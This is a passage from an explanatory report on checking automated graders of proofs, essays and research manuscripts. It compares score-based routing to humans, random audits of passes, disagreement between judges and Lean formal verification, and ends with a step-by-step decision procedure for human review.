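Gurin Schleifer and colleagues found that their graders were least accurate on middling biology answers, and they suggest automating the grades at the extremes and sending answers with middling scores to people. But the grader assigns those scores, so the answers people receive may be very different from the middling answers they need to check.

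If a person checked only the proofs to which ProofAutoGrader gave one of the two middle labels, they would see about 37 of the 162 near misses, or 23%. The other 125 would keep their automatic grades, including the 98 that the grader labelled Correct. The person would also see at most 101 of the 238 proofs that experts considered partly right, because the grader labelled the other 137 Incorrect.

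The proofs sent to people would also include some that didn't need checking. Based on the published accuracy figures, as many as 237 of the 1,000 proofs could have received middle labels. A random sample of 237 would contain about 38 near misses, so if the queue was that long, routing by score was no better than random selection at finding them. Routing would look somewhat better if the queue was shorter.

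The result is worse for false passes if people check only the proofs with middle labels. When a user accepts only proofs labelled Correct, those with a middle label have already been rejected, so checking them might rescue some correct proofs but can't catch any false passes.

Routing by score can work with a different grader. The section on test design describes a grader whose errors have a standard deviation of one point at every level. It would give a 4, 5 or 6 to 87% of the proofs that deserve a 5, so a person who checked those three scores would see most of those proofs. The fine-tuned model in the biology study misjudged at most 1.5 of ten criteria on average at any level, so most answers that met five criteria would still have received a middling score. Routing fails when the grader gives middling work scores at the ends of the scale, as ProofAutoGrader did for most such work.

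A tester can use work with known reference grades to measure in advance how much of the partially correct work would reach a person. The grader's average error alone is not enough to determine this.

A grader's confidence could also help decide which grades a person should check. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with Jev, an inexpensive model that chooses among permitted answers and reports its confidence but writes no explanation. They compared its verdicts with human ratings of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. On six of the seven sets of work with graded scales, a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 57% to 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the seventh, a set of essays by language learners, the figure was 49%. Checking the least confident verdicts first would therefore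 have been somewhat better than checking at random on six of the sets, and no better on the language learners' essays.

### Auditing a random sample of passes

In a random audit, people check accepted work chosen without regard to its score or the grader's confidence. A near miss that received full marks is as likely to be checked as any other accepted work.

With the first mix of work, auditors who missed nothing would find about 28 flawed pieces among 100 passes, giving a 95% interval of about 20% to 37% for the true share. The audit measures precision directly, so the user doesn't need to know how much of the work is nearly right. If the mix shifted to that of the second row, a new audit of 100 passes would find about 45 flawed pieces. Comparing two audits of this size would detect such a change about three times in four.

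Audits are much better at measuring false passes than at removing them. If 508 of 1,000 pieces pass and people check 100 of those, about four fifths of the false passes remain. Audits can also miss rare errors altogether. If 1% of passes are flawed, an audit of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and people would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A clean audit of 100 is therefore little reassurance where one false pass could be disastrous.

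The audit should include some rejected work. If every piece has passed, the auditors know the grader's verdict before they start, and the calculus project suggested that seeing a grader's output may influence reviewers. Mixing in rejected pieces hides the verdict and also lets the auditors estimate false fails. As in a test set, the sample should come from many different problems.

### Using disagreement between judges

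If a second judge rejects what the first accepted, at least one of them is wrong or the marking scheme allows both grades, so checking that grade is probably more useful than checking a random pass. The majority vote of Grayzel's three judges accepted 418 proofs, of which 107 were false passes. The judges were split on 108 of the 418. A person who checked those 108 would have found 62 false passes, compared with about 28 in a random sample of the same size.

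Unlike a rule of unanimity, this keeps the 46 good proofs, but it still misses the 45 false passes that all three judges accepted.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement between graders is a sign of middling work. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had judges from five model families score conversations in which a chatbot offered emotional support. The judges disagreed most about conversations with middling scores. Scores differed about 15 times as much between judges as between two runs of the same judge, which is a good reason to use different models instead of running one repeatedly.

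Part of this peak could come from the limits of the scale, as in the physics study. The conversations also had no reliable human grades for comparison, so the result shows where the judges differed, not where they were wrong.

Some disagreement between judges comes from the rubric, and rewriting the rubric can remove it without a person checking each case. When Huang and colleagues rewrote their rubric in terms of things a judge could count, disagreement between strong judges fell by 85%, but a small, weak judge barely improved. If two capable judges repeatedly disagree on the same criterion, its wording is therefore the first thing to inspect.

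The more serious limit is that judges often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scales, 84 in all, and compared them with the verdicts of three language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched, even after allowing for how strict or lenient each judge generally is. For a second inexpensive grader, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

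Only ten of the three judges' 252 verdicts on these 84 errors differed from Jev's. A system that alerted a person whenever any judge disagreed with Jev would therefore have flagged at most ten of the errors. The judges also repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, and a system that sends only low-confidence grades to a person would not flag those.

The same problem limits cascades, in which an inexpensive grader grades the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a more expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch found that cascades often saved money, but with fast, cheaper judges in the second stage, they were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same data they used to test it. Combining the judges' scores into a jury also gave no clear improvement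 over the best judge.

Some of the shared errors may not be errors, because the judges may all have settled on an answer that some people also considered right. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. The study didn't include mathematical proofs, so the 96% figure may not apply to them, although Grayzel's judges also shared more errors than chance would explain.

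A person can help where another judge would not, but only if they see the case, so they need to check some of the work on which all the judges agree. Keeping the model that did the work off the panel also helps, because language-model judges tend to favour their own output, a bias that Rao and Callison-Burch note from earlier research.

### Formal checking and the 722 manuscripts

In mathematics, a proof written in a formal language such as Lean can be checked without relying on anyone's judgement of the argument. A recent release of research mathematics shows how this kind of check compares with the others.

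On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, a mistake for which an olympiad grader might deduct a single point. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used.

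Using scores to choose which grades a person checks would probably have missed the polished manuscript with one wrong sign. It resembles the near misses that ProofAutoGrader labelled Correct more than it resembles half-finished work, so it would likely have received a high score and stayed out of the queue for human review.

A random audit of 50 manuscripts would have had about a 19% chance of including at least one of the three, and an even chance would have required reading about 150. The auditor would still have had to notice the sign. Because two of the papers depended on the same construction, it would have been more efficient to start by checking the results that several manuscripts relied on.

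Using several judges might have caught the error if one had redone the calculation. But GPT-5.5 often missed reasoning errors in the university-level test by Kong and colleagues, so agreement between judges would have been weak evidence that every sign was right.

Lean would have rejected the invalid step. But not every result in the release had a formal proof, and OpenAI warned in its notes that those without one might contain errors, according to the technology reporter Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

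Lean verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but that statement may differ from the theorem that the author describes in words. For example, Lean's arithmetic for natural numbers has no negative values, so $3-5$ equals 0. Lean can therefore prove that two different numbers have a difference of zero, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A manuscript may also come with code for only one lemma, leaving the rest of the argument unchecked. A person still has to confirm that the definitions and the final statement are the intended ones and that the code covers the whole result, which is usually much less work than checking the proof.

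Lean also gives no partial credit. A proof with one repairable slip and a proof with no useful ideas both fail, so formal checking can determine whether a proof establishes a theorem but not whether a student deserves a 2 or a 5. It can't help grade essays or clinical notes, because their quality can't be captured in a formal statement.

The number of attempts behind a release affects how much checking it needs, because a false-pass rate that looks excellent in a balanced test can be too high when most attempts fail. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Suppose that, in a similar project, a model produced 350 correct results and 3,650 flawed ones, and a grader accepted all the correct results and only 1% of the flawed ones. About 37 of the results it accepted,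 nearly one in ten, would be flawed.

### A decision procedure

1. Estimate the cost of a false pass and the cost of a check. If $q\,s\,L>k$ even for the passes least likely to be flawed, a person should check every pass.
2. Run any mechanical check that the work allows, such as Lean for a proof or tests for a program. Have a person confirm that it checked the right claim.
3. Have at least two different judges grade the remaining work, neither of them the model that produced it. Send a person every pass on which they disagree, and rewrite any criterion that keeps dividing them.
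4. Audit a random sample of the passes on which the judges agree, mixed with some rejected work. A sample of 100 is a reasonable start if false passes are fairly common, but rare and costly ones need several hundred. Use the result to update $q$ and return to the first step.
5. Send middling scores to a person only if the exact grade has consequences, and only after a test has shown that middling work usually receives middling scores.
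6. Repeat the audit when the grader, the type of task or the model that produces the work changes. A rise in the pass rate is also a reason to repeat it, because near misses can raise the pass rate without any increase in correct work.
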